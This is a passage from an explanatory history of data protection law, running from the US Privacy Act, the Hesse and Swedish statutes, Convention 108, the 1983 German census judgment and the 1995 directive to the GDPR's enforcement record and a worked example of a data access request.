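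| Supervisory body | Federal Privacy Board | Privacy Protection Commission | Privacy Protection Study Commission |
| Its main power | To order violators to stop | To inspect, investigate and report | To study and recommend |

The senators said they dropped the Board's power to issue orders because they did not have enough evidence to justify a strong regulator. The 1973 committee had also cited a lack of evidence when it set aside a fear. The senators preferred to let individuals enforce their rights through each agency's procedures and then in the federal courts. They also did not want the new body to begin as an adversary of the agencies whose cooperation it needed. They left open the possibility that Congress might add regulatory powers later.

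The final Act became law on 31 December 1974 and kept much of the fair information code for federal files. Agencies had to publish notices of their record systems, let people see and correct their records, and limit how they shared them. People could sue, and some violations were crimes. The Act also barred federal, state and local agencies from withholding a legal benefit because someone refused to give a Social Security number, with exceptions for numbers that a federal statute required and for certain older systems.

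The Act went further than the five principles by allowing agencies to keep only information that was relevant and necessary to an official purpose, and by restricting records of how people used their rights of free speech, religion and assembly. These limits were deliberate. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wrote that it was not enough to give the individual a right to inspect a file and then leave him to fight the government in court. Holt quotes the historian Margaret O'Mara's complaint that the privacy laws of the period never addressed whether the government should have gathered the information in the first place. That is too harsh on the text of the Act, but in practice each agency made the first judgement of what was necessary, and no regulator could overrule it.

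The exceptions were also wide. An agency could share a record without consent for a "routine use" it had announced in advance, if that use was compatible with the original purpose. Zang considers the Act's two basic weaknesses to be its generous exemptions for intelligence and law enforcement and a commission without enforcement powers. Secret files on political opponents were a major reason the Act passed, yet investigative agencies had the most room to avoid it.

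Zang also argues that the courts later weakened the Act. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a man whose Social Security number the Labor Department had disclosed could not claim the Act's minimum payment of $1,000 without proving actual damage. This brought back an obstacle the 1973 committee had identified, because the harm from a leaked record is often real but hard to express in money.

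### Why companies were left out

Holt thinks that the politicians of the 1960s and 1970s were so worried about a central government file that they overlooked the danger of private ones. Companies went on to become the main keepers of Americans' personal data. O'Mara likewise argues that the decision to regulate the government but not private industry helped today's technology companies grow so large.

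In 1974, an ACLU representative told the Senate that the five largest retail credit companies held files on 54 million people, and that a Connecticut bureau supplied life insurers with medical information on 13 million.

The 1973 committee wanted its code to cover private systems, and the bill that Ervin and his colleagues introduced would have covered them too. Businesses objected to the cost and pointed out that the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already regulated credit files. Westin, a critic of data banks, warned against trying to register "tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind" and proposed a commission to study private systems first. The senators agreed that they had not heard enough evidence to write good rules for companies.

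There was also a principled reason to begin with the government. It can compel people to answer its questions, and they cannot go to a competitor instead. The 1973 committee had found some evidence that competition restrained companies, particularly those, such as banks, that needed customers to help keep their records accurate. That argument was weaker for credit bureaus, because their customers were lenders and shops rather than the people in the files.

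O'Mara's claim about the size of technology companies is harder to establish, because several European countries passed laws in the 1970s that covered private firms, and American technology companies still became dominant there. A broader Privacy Act might have changed how these companies behaved more than how large they became.

The stronger criticism is that Congress put off deciding what to do about private data banks. It asked the study commission to examine them and make recommendations. The commission reported in 1977, and Congress did not extend the Privacy Act to companies.

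## The first data protection statutes, in Hesse and Sweden, 1970 to 1973

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection act in October 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in April 1973, both before the US Congress passed the Privacy Act. Both governments were enthusiastic users of computers, and both had concerns besides privacy. Hesse also wanted to stop its parliament from losing power to officials with computers, and the Swedish inquiry began with the public's right to read official documents.

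### Hesse computerises its administration

In December 1969 the Hessian parliament, the Landtag, created a central computing office for the state and regional computing centres for its municipalities. The government planned to computerise the whole public administration by 1980. Pohle's *Zu den gesellschaftlichen Auswirkungen zunehmender Verdatung und Automation* quotes the programme that the central office published in 1970. The office wanted to exploit electronic data processing to the full and also to counter "the danger of technocratic forms of rule", meaning government by specialists who present political choices as technical necessities.

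The *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht* (Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter, 1972), the data protection commissioner's first annual report, describes how far Hesse had computerized its administration. Well over 100 card files held each citizen's basic details, such as name, address and date of birth, because every office collected its own information. An integrated computer system would need to store these details only once. By the end of 1971 computers were doing 157 administrative tasks completely and 87 partly, and officials planned to add about 250 more.

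The commissioner thought better information helped citizens too, since offices make bad decisions when their facts are old or incomplete. But like Henderson in the United States, he saw that scattered files had protected people and that an integrated system would end that protection.

Hassemer, in *Über die absehbare Zukunft des Datenschutzes*, recalled 25 years later that the Hessian government was determined to modernise its administration. The data protection act was part of that programme, not the work of opponents of computers. Ministers told the Landtag that they wanted to prevent harmful effects in advance. Both sides knew that the technology was changing too fast for the act to last, and preferred passing an incomplete law to waiting for a perfect one that would come too late.

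### What the act of 1970 covered

Hesse's act had only 17 sections. It covered all material that public bodies prepared for machine processing, all the data they stored and all the results of the processing. It did not cover paper files or private firms. Hesse left firms out because its rules might have conflicted with federal law, and because a firm could easily have avoided them, such as by moving its computer to another state.

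Unlike most later data protection laws, Hesse's act also covered data that were not personal. When a senior state authority asked whether it covered purely technical data, the commissioner answered that it did. Such data could reveal something about people once an office combined them with other files. The Landtag also wanted the act to stop power from shifting away from parliament, and a government can gain power from data that identify nobody.

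The rules on personal data were thin. Offices had to prevent unauthorised people from reading, changing, retrieving or destroying data, but the act did not define who was authorised. For example, when a church organisation asked a municipality to have the computing centre send it the complete file of residents, the act did not settle whether the municipality could agree.

People could demand that wrong entries be corrected, but they had no right to see the entries. Between taking office in June 1971 and reporting in March 1972, the commissioner received no complaints from citizens. Because people could discover a mistake only by chance, he did not conclude that the files were accurate. He advised offices to answer citizens' questions about their data, though the act did not require it.

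A police information system due to start in 1973 would hold entries that could seriously affect people who never saw them. Officers at about 30 terminals would be able to call up a person's record within seconds, including labels such as "violent", "mentally ill" or "malingerer". The officer on the case would usually decide alone which labels to enter. The commissioner accepted that detectives needed to record suspicions and could not let suspects check them. He asked for a log of every query so that somebody could trace misuse afterwards.

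The act's main innovation was the commissioner. The Landtag elected him on the government's proposal, and nobody could give him instructions. Public bodies had to answer his questions and anyone could complain to him, but he could not order an office to do anything. Legal scholars doubted that he would achieve much without that power. He replied that an official with that power would have to belong to the executive and answer to a minister, and so be part of the apparatus he was supposed to watch. That was a serious difficulty under Hesse's constitution, but not everywhere. Sweden, where agencies have traditionally been more independent of ministers, soon gave a public authority power over files held by others.

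The commissioner had mixed success in his first years. The university in Marburg sent him no account of its data processing, although the responsible minister asked for it several times. *Computers and Privacy*, an appendix to the 1973 report of the American advisory committee on personal data systems, described his second year as "mild philosophical frustration, punctuated by occasional practical victories". He learned about a computer in a university clinic from a newspaper story about a fire, but he stopped the release of criminal records to a private research centre. His original budget provided for one official and one typist, while the state and its municipalities expected to spend about 80 million marks a year on data processing.

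### Parliament and the planners

Two of the act's provisions were not about privacy. The first gave the Landtag and its party groups a right to information from the state's computers, and gave local councils a similar right. The answers could not include details about identifiable people. If an office did not answer properly, the Landtag could ask the commissioner to find out why. The second required the commissioner to watch whether data processing shifted power between parliament and government, within local government, or between the state and its municipalities, and allowed him to suggest countermeasures.

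The commissioner worried about the use of computers in planning, but not in routine work such as calculating pensions, which only applied laws that parliament had already passed. Suppose a government uses a computer model to plan hospitals, schools and bus routes together, and an opposition member proposes building one of the hospitals in another town. The minister replies that this would disrupt the bus routes and school places, and has printouts to support the claim. Without access to the model, the member cannot find out whether the answer rests on poor data or on a political assumption. Every amendment then seems to damage a carefully adjusted system, and parliament looks like a troublemaker. The commissioner feared that this would eventually undermine parliament's democratic credibility.

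He did not treat this outcome as certain, because computer planning also requires officials to spell out their goals, which might improve parliamentary debate. Either way, he thought parliament would lose power if it did without the new methods. A fully separate system would need something like a second administration to run it, so he preferred that members share the government's systems, provided they had a say in the design. He also wanted to keep members' use of the systems secret, so that a party could test an unusual plan without ministers watching.

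The right to information was weak because an office had to answer a question only if it already had a program that could do so. A party that asked how many families in each district received housing benefit would get nothing if the payment program did not count by district, even if the figures were in the payment files. In 1972 suitable programs existed for official statistics but not for ordinary administrative files. The commissioner's second report (Hessischer Landtag, 1973) begins its part on the separation of powers with the heading "No new developments". He saw no immediate threat to the balance of power, and the Landtag had not yet asked him to investigate a poor answer.

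The American committee thought the Hesse act seemed designed more to protect the state's data and government than its people. That criticism is fair about people's rights over their own files, which were weak. But the committee overlooked part of the act's purpose, because monitoring the balance of power protected the citizens' elected representatives against the government.

### What became of the wider duties

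Some other German states showed less interest in the balance of power. According to Hesse's data protection commissioner, Christian Democrats in Rhineland-Palatinate proposed a supervisory committee that would deal only with personal rights, and a Hamburg draft also left out monitoring of the separation of powers. A draft in North Rhine-Westphalia kept that monitoring, and Bavaria gave its parliament access to certain stored data.

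Hesse kept the duties and at first strengthened them. The Hessischer Landtag's second act, the *Hessisches Datenschutzgesetz* (1978), made protecting the constitutional order from changes caused by automated data processing one of its two stated purposes. Parliament could demand a list of the files and programs suitable for its questions, and could get direct access to the data if technical safeguards kept personal details out. The act also gave people the right to see their own data. However, its rules on handling data now protected only personal data, so they no longer covered an office's technical calculations.

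Pohle writes that Hesse's act protected institutions as well as individuals until 2018. That year the state rewrote the act to fit the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The new version kept parliament's right to information and the old condition on it. In DATUREX's English translation of the section, *§ 29 HDSIG*, an office must answer only if "evaluation programs are available".

The present commissioner's introduction to the law, in HBDI's *Hessisches Datenschutz- und Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2023), mentions the original task of monitoring the separation of powers as part of the act's history. Its discussion of the purpose of data protection today focuses on the power that organisations gain over the people whose data they hold.

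Pohle attributes the change to the wider German debate, whose focus shifted in the 1970s from society to the individual, and from politics and system design to law. In 1971 a group of experts under Wilhelm Steinmüller had still defined data protection for the federal interior ministry as the prevention of all undesirable consequences of information processing, including damage to parliament. Pohle's stated aim is to challenge the present focus on individual privacy, and he gives less attention to the practical weakness of the Hessian duty. The first commissioner warned that shifts in the balance of power were hard to notice. Parliament also could not be relied on to complain, because its majority normally supports the government.

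### Sweden before the census

The trouble in Sweden started when a company microfilmed a local housing authority's records, stored the data on a computer and sold them. It could do this because Swedish law gives everyone access to official documents. In 1967 Kurt Hugosson, a Social Democratic member of parliament who had run Gothenburg's city statistics office, asked the justice minister to let authorities keep such data secret. Ilshammar recounts that the minister saw a larger problem in combining data from different records, but offered no immediate change in the law.

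Hugosson and a colleague tried again in January 1969, and that April the government appointed a committee on public access and secrecy. The committee had to extend the public's right of access to documents stored on computers, and also consider whether to limit that right to protect privacy.

Ilshammar counted the bills and formal questions about computers in the Swedish parliament from 1960 to 1973, and classed each as favourable, critical or without a clear position. The number rose markedly from 1968, and between 1969 and 1970 the tone changed abruptly from approval to criticism. He also counted 133 initiatives on privacy, 96 from the three non-socialist parties and 37 from the Social Democrats and Communists.

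These counts are rough. Ilshammar had to judge the intention behind many vague proposals, and until 1971 members often introduced the same bill in both chambers, so it counted twice. Some of the privacy initiatives concerned the collective affiliation of trade union members to the Social Democratic Party rather than computers. The non-socialist parties attacked this practice as a violation of political freedom.

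Sweden was also unusually exposed to the problem. It had an efficient population register, everyone had an identity number, the authorities had adopted computers early, and the right of access made personal data easier to buy than in other countries.

### The census of October 1970

The 1970 census brought these issues to the wider public. Parliament had passed the census law without debate in the chamber, and the questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965. Privacy had hardly come up in the general election that September. When the forms were due in October, the reaction surprised the authorities.

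Many of the critics' arguments were about computers in general. They thought that collecting so much information gave the authorities too much power, and they invoked George Orwell's *1984*. They also objected to the linking of files and to Statistics Sweden, the agency in charge of the census, selling personal data to companies. One complaint specific to the census was easier to fix. In blocks of flats, residents had to hand their completed forms to the landlord's representative, who could read them. Late in the collection period, the agency let them send the forms directly to the municipality.

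Of the four national newspapers, *Expressen* and *Svenska Dagbladet* published by far the most articles during the press storm over the census, and both attacked Statistics Sweden in their editorials. *Dagens Nyheter* ran no editorials on the census, although it had the same owner and liberal outlook as *Expressen*. *Svenska Dagbladet* had printed no articles about the census during the election campaign a month earlier.

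In late autumn Statistics Sweden surveyed the public.

| Answer | Percent |
|---|---|
| The census was useful to Swedish society | 71 |
| Giving the details made no difference to me | 86 |
| I felt uneasy about giving some details | 13 |
| There is a risk that the data will leak | 35 |
| I have recently heard criticism of the census | 55 |

Most people had heard of the controversy through the daily newspapers. Residents of Stockholm and people in academic occupations were more critical than others. Citizens sent 23 complaints to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises public authorities. Ilshammar concludes that nobody can settle for certain whether the newspapers reflected public concern or created it.

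The survey does not show that people were content with the computer files, because a person can find a census useful, answer it calmly and still expect the data to leak. A small minority can also undermine a census. The American committee pointed out that a highly automated system can fail if a few percent of people refuse to cooperate, and it reported that the Swedish government feared for the validity of the whole census.

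### The committee's compromise

When the new members of parliament met in October 1970, every party except the governing Social Democrats questioned ministers about the census or computer files. They agreed that privacy was in danger, but the non-socialist parties blamed the state's records, while the Communists worried more about private firms, and especially that credit files might fall into foreign hands.

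The census controversy also changed the committee's work. At the start of 1970 its members had provisionally favoured a modernised secrecy act and a separate act on access to information. Their minutes show a clear turn towards privacy after October, and in May 1971 the government extended their task to include a data act for the public and private sectors.

In spring 1972 the non-socialist parties and the Communists together refused to fund a central population register. Its supporters argued that all the data already existed in other systems and that the register would improve security and privacy. The majority answered, in Ilshammar's summary, that "laws should come first and computers next", and stopped the project until the committee had proposed a data act.

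The parties hardly disagreed in the committee. The main conflict was between public bodies, particularly over what Statistics Sweden wanted. Its expert, Edmund Rapaport, differed from the others on the further use of identity numbers and on the powers of the planned supervisory authority, but the members found compromises that Statistics Sweden could accept. Private companies took little interest. Some people in the public debate had called for a ban on computer files about people, or on identity numbers, but neither proposal succeeded. Either ban would have seriously disrupted authorities that relied on such data, which Statistics Sweden also sold.

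The committee reported in June 1972, and on 12 April 1973 parliament adopted the Data Act in nearly the form the committee had proposed. Anyone setting up a computer file containing personal data first needed a licence from a new authority, the Data Inspection Board. The Board could set conditions for the file, change them later and, as a last resort, withdraw the licence. For example, it could allow a mail-order company to keep a computer file of its customers but not to sell it. The American committee rejected licensing in 1973, and Sweden later gave it up.

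| | Hesse, 1970 | Sweden, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose files | Public bodies | Public bodies and private organisations |
| Which data | Everything prepared for or stored by machine | Personal data |
| Condition for starting a file | None | A licence |
| Supervisor's strongest power | To report and recommend | To withdraw the licence |
| Access for others | Parliament and councils could request figures | Anyone could request official recordings, under separate rules |

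The Swedish government expected the number of computer files with personal data to keep growing under licensing. In the bill that introduced it, the government estimated that there were 4,000 such files and that about 500 more would be added each year, which would double the total in eight years. The Act took effect on 1 July 1973 with a one-year transition period. If the Board had to decide on all 4,000 existing files in that year, it would have needed to handle about 16 every working day, leaving little time to examine each one closely.

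Ilshammar concludes that the Act restricted access to personal data "at least on paper", while authorities could go on using and expanding their files. In his view, politicians could overcome resistance to computers only by bringing the files under public control. The forecast supports him, but the number of files alone cannot show that licensing failed, because the Act was supposed to control the files. A better test would be how often the Board refused a licence or imposed conditions that changed what an organisation did. His study ends with the passage of the Act, before the Board had made any such decisions.

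### Had Swedes agreed on what a computer was?

Ilshammar explains these events with a theory from the sociology of technology. Different groups may understand a new technology differently and come to agree over time, a process called stabilisation. Closure occurs if their agreement ends the argument. In his account, Swedes saw the computer as a calculating machine for engineers in the 1950s, an office machine in the early 1960s, and a surveillance tool by 1970. The Data Act marked stabilisation but not closure, because the government and parliament both called it only a first step.

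Events in Hesse support the idea that a computer has no single obvious meaning. In the same month as the Swedish census dispute, and with similar machines in mind, the Hessian Landtag passed a law that addressed a danger Sweden's Data Act did not, the loss of parliament's power. The Swedish debate of 1973 also fits this idea, since nearly every bill and speech was critical of the technology.

Other evidence fits less well. Ilshammar describes the early 1960s as a time of harmony about computers, but he notes that Swedes had argued about automation and unemployment in the election year of 1956. His evidence for the later change comes mostly from parliament, the committee and four newspapers, while the survey suggests that the census did not trouble most people much. The politicians did not fully agree on what computers meant either. Some feared the state and others feared companies, and Statistics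 Sweden still regarded its files as useful tools. They agreed on a procedure, licensing, which each of them could accept without settling what computers were for or whose use of them was most dangerous.

The theory is also hard to disprove. If the meaning of computers was both settled and open after 1973, a quiet decade and a new controversy would fit equally well. A stricter version would predict that politicians raised other worries about computers, such as jobs, less often once surveillance was the accepted danger. Ilshammar's count cannot test this because it stops in the year the Act passed. He does cite the Swedish computer scientist Sten Henriksson, who thought that privacy remained a popular issue long after most politicians and trade unionists had lost interest. If Henriksson was right, the public saw computers as instruments of surveillance for longer than the people who had written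 that view into law.

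## How national laws became one European regime, 1977 to 2026

Twelve Western European countries had a national data protection law by the end of 1988, according to a list by CIPIL, a law research centre at the University of Cambridge. The laws had similar principles but placed different requirements on companies. In Britain a firm had to list its customer file in a public register, while in West Germany it usually had to appoint an officer to oversee its data processing.

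Human rights lawyers wanted these laws to converge so that people would have the same protection everywhere. Trade officials wanted them to converge because they feared governments would use privacy as a reason to stop data from crossing borders. Trade had little to do with the West German laws, but it mattered a lot in Britain, and it gave the European institutions their legal power to act in 1995.

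### A ban with exceptions in West Germany

In 1969 the Bundestag, the elected house of the West German parliament, asked for a general law on data processing. The federal government still thought in 1971 that existing law was sufficient, and at least 130 laws already touched on the handling of personal data. The government presented a bill in 1973, but the Bundestag sent it back for further study, and it became law only in 1977. Riccardi (1983) reports in *The German Federal Data Protection Act of 1977* that even the law's supporters called it no more than an acceptable compromise.

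The act's main innovation was a general ban on processing personal data unless a legal rule allowed it or the person concerned had agreed, normally in writing. A mail-order firm could store a customer's address because it needed the address to deliver the goods, but it needed a separate justification to sell the address. Unlike Hesse's law of 1970, the act covered private firms. It gave a person's address and religion the same basic protection, which avoided arguments about which facts were sensitive.

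The act protected people only if their data were in a "file", and commentators disagreed about whether a file had to be sortable by two features or four. It exempted the press and any handwritten files that an organisation kept for its own use. Some critics thought consent meant little when a person needed a loan or a public benefit, and one suggested removing consent from the act.

Foreign trade was not a motive. A leading German commentary, which Riccardi cites, called the act's effects on international transfers incidental.

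### Guidelines for trade and a convention for rights

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich market economies, came to data protection through economics. In 1968 it was worried about gaps in computer technology between its members. By the late 1970s it was worried about national laws, some of which barred the export of personal data under certain conditions, as *Transborder Data Flow* (1982) notes. For example, the Swedish authority could stop an insurer from sending customers' names to a British firm to print membership cards, because Britain had no data protection law. The authority did refuse some exports to Britain.

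Critics of restrictions on data exports suspected "data protectionism", the use of privacy rules to shelter domestic computer firms from foreign competition. Their suspicion had some basis. At an OECD meeting in 1977, Louis Joinet, a French magistrate who helped shape his country's data protection law, stressed the economic value of data and the national interest in it. But a country with a strict law also had a good reason to restrict exports, since a company could otherwise escape the law by sending its files abroad.

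In 1978 the OECD asked a group of experts under the Australian judge Michael Kirby to find common rules. The OECD's non-binding *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) contained eight principles close to the American fair information practices. Under the guidelines, member states were to avoid "unjustified obstacles" to data flows in the name of privacy. Peter Hustinx, later the EU's data protection supervisor, points out in *EU Data Protection Law* that the guidelines covered only data that endangered privacy or liberty, and did not require an organisation to have a lawful ground for processing data. Both limits made the guidelines easier to accept for countries that preferred lighter regulation.

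The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, acted for a different reason. Its human rights convention of 1950 protected private life, but in the early 1970s its experts found that this protection was vague and aimed mainly at public authorities, and that it did little to prevent misuse by companies. After issuing two sets of recommendations, it opened Convention 108, the first binding international agreement on data protection, for signature in January 1981. A country had to put the convention's principles into its own law before it could join. The convention also required special safeguards for data on race, political opinions, religion, health, sexual life and criminal convictions. Its members added a requirement for an independent supervisory authority in a 2001 protocol.

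The two texts were similar partly because some experts, including Joinet, worked for both organisations. *Data Protection and Right to Privacy* (2020), a doctoral thesis that uses interviews and archives from the period, describes how their meetings produced a community of specialists who agreed on what the law should contain. Most of them held a liberal view of privacy that valued individual autonomy and consent. Other views, including Marxist criticism of the economic use of personal data, had less influence on the rules.

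### Why Britain gave in

Convention 108 also barred members from blocking data exports to one another merely to protect privacy. Joining therefore protected a country's computer and financial firms from such bans, which members could still impose on non-members.

The British government had shown little enthusiasm for a data protection law, and ministers did not take up an official committee's 1978 plan for an independent authority. They changed course after 1981, chiefly because businesses feared that foreign authorities would cut them off from European data. There seem to have been few documented refusals to allow transfers, but a company deciding where to put a computer centre had to consider the risk of future ones.

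The Data Protection Act of 1984 did roughly what the convention required. It covered only data that a machine could process automatically, so a manager could avoid it by keeping remarks about staff on paper. Users of personal data had to register with a new official, the Data Protection Registrar, who could refuse an application or order changes. People gained a right to see computer records about them. Fear of lost trade explains this law better than it explains the others described here.

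### The census judgment of 1983

In West Germany the most important change came from citizens who did not want to answer a census. Parliament had ordered it for 1983, with more than 150 questions, according to Shaw in *Privacy Law and History*. Towns could use the answers to correct their registers of residents, and statistical offices could pass individual records, without names, to ministries and municipalities. Many Germans also remembered how the Nazi state had used official records.

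Thirty people brought the six complaints that the court decided that December. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) allowed the questions, subject to extra safeguards, but struck down the provisions for using the answers to correct registers and for passing them to other authorities for administrative use. The judges thought some of the public alarm came from misunderstanding. They also accepted that only experts could fully grasp what modern data processing could do, so citizens might reasonably fear that somebody was building profiles of them.

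Suppose a student truthfully reports that she lives in a flat where she has never registered. The act forbade officials to use her answer against her, but once the town had corrected its register, other offices would rely on the new entry without knowing where it came from. Correcting the register requires knowing whose answer it is, which a statistician counting millions of answers does not need to know.

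The court created a right to "informational self-determination", under which people decide in principle who may learn and use their data. The state may restrict this right only for an overriding public interest, through a clear and proportionate statute with safeguards. The court reasoned partly that people who do not know whether somebody is recording their attendance at a meeting may stay away, and that democracy needs them to take part. Although this concern went beyond the individual, the court's main remedy was an individual right over personal data. The government held the census in 1987 under a revised law.

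The judgment influenced lawyers well beyond Germany, though Hustinx warns against confusing it with Convention 108. Under the German approach, any processing without the person's consent interferes with a basic right and needs a justification. The convention sets conditions that all processing must meet, but it does not treat all processing as an interference.

The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger is more critical. In *Paradigm shift* he calls the new right a "sleight-of-hand" and asks how people who live among others can be the sole judges of information about themselves. He accepts that the court understood this problem, and blames later lawyers for remembering the court's phrase but forgetting its qualifications.

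### The directive of 1995

When the European Commission proposed a common law in September 1990, five of the twelve member states (Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain) had no general data protection act. A year earlier, the French authority had allowed the carmaker Fiat to send staff records from France to Italy only after Fiat's Italian company promised by contract to protect them. The Commission argued that such differences between national laws would obstruct the single market, in which goods, services and workers were supposed to move freely.

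After four years of negotiation, the EU adopted the Data Protection Directive in 1995. It required every member state to protect personal data and have an independent authority, and it barred member states from restricting data flows to one another on privacy grounds. It also listed six grounds for processing personal data. A company could send data outside the EU only if the destination gave adequate protection or an exception applied. Countries outside the EU now faced the kind of pressure that Convention 108 had put on Britain.

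Because the directive focused on the market, it did not cover state security, defence or criminal law enforcement, although secret police files had been among the earliest reasons for public fear. National laws and Convention 108 could still apply to these areas. The Hessian parliament's right to information from government computers did not become a European rule either. The lack of such a right in other parliaments did not harm any company's business, so the Commission had no market reason to extend it.

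### From licences to a company's own records

A 1997 essay by Mayer-Schönberger sorted the European laws into generations, and Meneghetti's thesis on individual control over data describes the early ones in detail. The first generation, which included the laws of Hesse and Sweden, tried to control the computers themselves. Its rules covered files, accuracy and security, and gave the people in the files few rights. The second, which included the laws of France and Austria, gave individuals more rights as smaller, cheaper computers spread in the later 1970s. After the census judgment, the third tried to let people take part in decisions about their data at every stage. Because individuals are usually weaker than organisations, the fourth strengthened their rights and made some protections impossible to waive.

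The division into generations is only approximate. Mayer-Schönberger put the West German act of 1977 in the first generation, but Meneghetti moves it to the second because of its language and the rights it gave individuals. Hesse's law also tried to protect parliament, an aim that tends to be overlooked when the history is told as a shift from controlling machines to protecting individuals.

According to Mayer-Schönberger, lawmakers turned to individual rights because licensing systems could not keep up with the growth of computing. Sweden's experience supports this. But the American advisory committee of 1973 rejected licensing and proposed individual rights in the same month that Sweden's licensing system began, so overloaded licensing offices cannot be the whole explanation.

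Supervision changed along with the rights.

| System | What an organisation does before it starts | When the authority looks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Applies and waits for permission | Before each file begins | Sweden, 1973 |
| Notification | Sends a description of its processing | Mostly afterwards, with advance checks in risky cases | The 1995 directive |
| Self-documentation | Writes and keeps its own records | Usually when a complaint, leak or inquiry gives it a reason | The GDPR, 2018 |

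Letting organisations keep their own records saves a small shop from sending the authority forms that it will never read, but the authority may not learn about a harmful system until somebody complains. An organisation must assess the danger in advance if its plans are likely to create a high risk for people, but it has to consult the authority only if it cannot reduce that risk.

### What the GDPR changed

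The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2012, and it has applied since May 2018. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, whereas a regulation applies directly. The Commission wanted a single set of rules for business and estimated that this would save companies 2.3 billion euros a year. Privacy campaigners wanted stronger rights and real penalties. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance strengthened their case during the negotiations.

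The General Data Protection Regulation tightened the rules on consent, introduced very large fines and gave national authorities a procedure for deciding cross-border cases together. It also applied to companies outside the EU that offered goods or services to people there or monitored their behaviour. *Regime Change?* (Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, 2016) found that it tightened the rules on collecting data but had mixed effects on the rules about using data for new purposes and keeping it longer.

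The underlying principles were still those of the 1970s. Tene, in *Privacy*, had complained in 2010 that the earlier framework relied on concepts from the age of mainframe computers, even though cloud services and phone apps involved so many companies that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what. The EPP Group, the main centre-right group in the European Parliament, warned in *New General Data Protection Regulation is response to questions of past century* that Europe would fall behind unless it adapted its law to the data revolution.

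Mayer-Schönberger objects that the law often leaves people to protect themselves by reading a consent notice. Lift passengers, by comparison, don't test the emergency brake before getting in, because the owner has to make it safe. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) likewise observed in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* that many people click "I agree" to anything. But the regulation also requires organisations to keep data secure and limit their use even when a person has agreed to everything, and Mayer-Schönberger himself sees its fines and stronger institutions as a turn towards holding organisations accountable.

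### A request for a file

Suppose Marta Novak, who lives in Vienna, cancels her membership of a gym chain based in Munich. The gym disputes her notice period, and she emails to ask for everything it holds about her. She does not have to give a reason or pay a fee. The gym usually has one month to respond, but it can take up to three if the request is complicated and it tells her so within the first month. It must give her a copy of her data and explain why it uses the data, who receives it, how long the gym will keep it and where the gym got it.

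After three weeks the gym refuses Marta's request because the file contains confidential staff notes. It has to explain the refusal and tell her she can complain. It may refuse a request outright if it can show that it is clearly unfounded or excessive, and it may hide details that would harm somebody else, such as the name of a member who complained about her. Notes about Marta are still her personal data, so the gym cannot withhold the whole file.

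Marta complains to the Austrian authority. Because the gym's head office is in Munich, the Bavarian authority leads the case and sends the Austrians a draft decision. If the Austrians object and the two authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, settles the dispute. Marta can go to court if she hears nothing about her complaint for three months.

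The investigators find a note that reads "says she hurt her back, probably exaggerating", and they find that the gym has refused 40 other requests in the same way. They order the gym to hand over the file with other people's names blacked out. The remark about her back is health data, so the gym also needs an exception to the ban on using such data. Marta can have a wrong date corrected, but an employee's opinion that she was exaggerating is harder to correct.

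The maximum fine for violating people's rights is 20 million euros or 4 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the gym turns over 50 million euros, 4 percent is 2 million, so the maximum is 20 million. If it turns over 800 million, the maximum is 32 million. The authority must choose a proportionate sum, considering factors such as intent, earlier violations and cooperation, and might settle on 60,000 euros. The money goes to the state, so Marta would have to claim compensation separately and prove that she had suffered damage. The gym can challenge the fine in court.

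The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would make it easier to refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Companies complain that people use these requests to collect evidence for lawsuits. But Marta needs the file partly because she is in a dispute with the gym, and a broad reading of "abuse" could deny people access when it is most useful to them.

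### The enforcement record

The Commission's review of the GDPR in July 2024 counted more than 6,680 fines, worth about 4.2 billion euros. By January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper put the total at about 7.1 billion. More than half of that came from Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European head offices. These were the four largest fines at that point, by the amounts the authorities first imposed:

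| Company | Authority | Year | Million euros | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | Ireland | 2023 | 1,200 | Sending data to the United States |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | 2021 | 746 | Targeted advertising |
| TikTok | Ireland | 2025 | 530 | Transfers of data to China |
| Meta (Instagram) | Ireland | 2022 | 405 | Children's data |

The largest fine, about a sixth of the total, was for transferring data across a border, the same issue that had worried the OECD's trade officials. The companies contested these decisions in court, so the totals are for fines imposed, not fines collected. In Ireland a company does not have to pay until a court has confirmed the fine or rejected its appeal.

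Few complaints lead to a fine. The Austrian campaign group noyb, which brings many complaints itself, calculated from the authorities' figures that on average 1.3 percent of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. The Commission's figures give a similar rate of about one fine for every 90 complaints, based on more than 100,000 complaints a year, or at least 600,000 over six years. The share of complaints that lead to a fine is lower still, because some fines follow data leaks or the authorities' own inquiries.

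The authorities have a reasonable defence for fining so rarely. If the gym sends Marta her file after one phone call from an official, she has what she wanted and a fine would add little. Some complaints are mistaken or concern matters the law does not cover, and an authority can issue a reprimand or order a change without imposing a fine. The low rate of fines therefore does not prove that 98 or 99 percent of complainants were let down, though it does give companies that break the rules little reason to expect a fine.

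Delay is harder to defend. The Commission found that the median time to handle a complaint ranged from one to twelve months across countries, but the cases against the largest companies took far longer. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept the use of their data for advertising. Ireland's regulator announced its decisions more than four and a half years later, in January 2023. It had at first accepted much of Meta's legal argument and proposed far smaller fines. Other national authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board overruled it, and the fines came to 390 million euros. The cooperation procedure produced a stricter result, but the companies kept using the data in the meantime.

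In November 2025 the EU adopted a further regulation that normally gives authorities 15 months to propose a decision in cross-border cases, with extensions for complicated ones. It applies from April 2027.

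## The rule on decisions made by machines, 1978 to 2026

Most of the GDPR is about how organisations handle records, but Article 22 limits the decisions about people that they may leave to machines without meaningful human involvement. It is the closest European data protection law came to answering the fear of rule by machines. The idea came from France, after a dispute over a plan to link government files.

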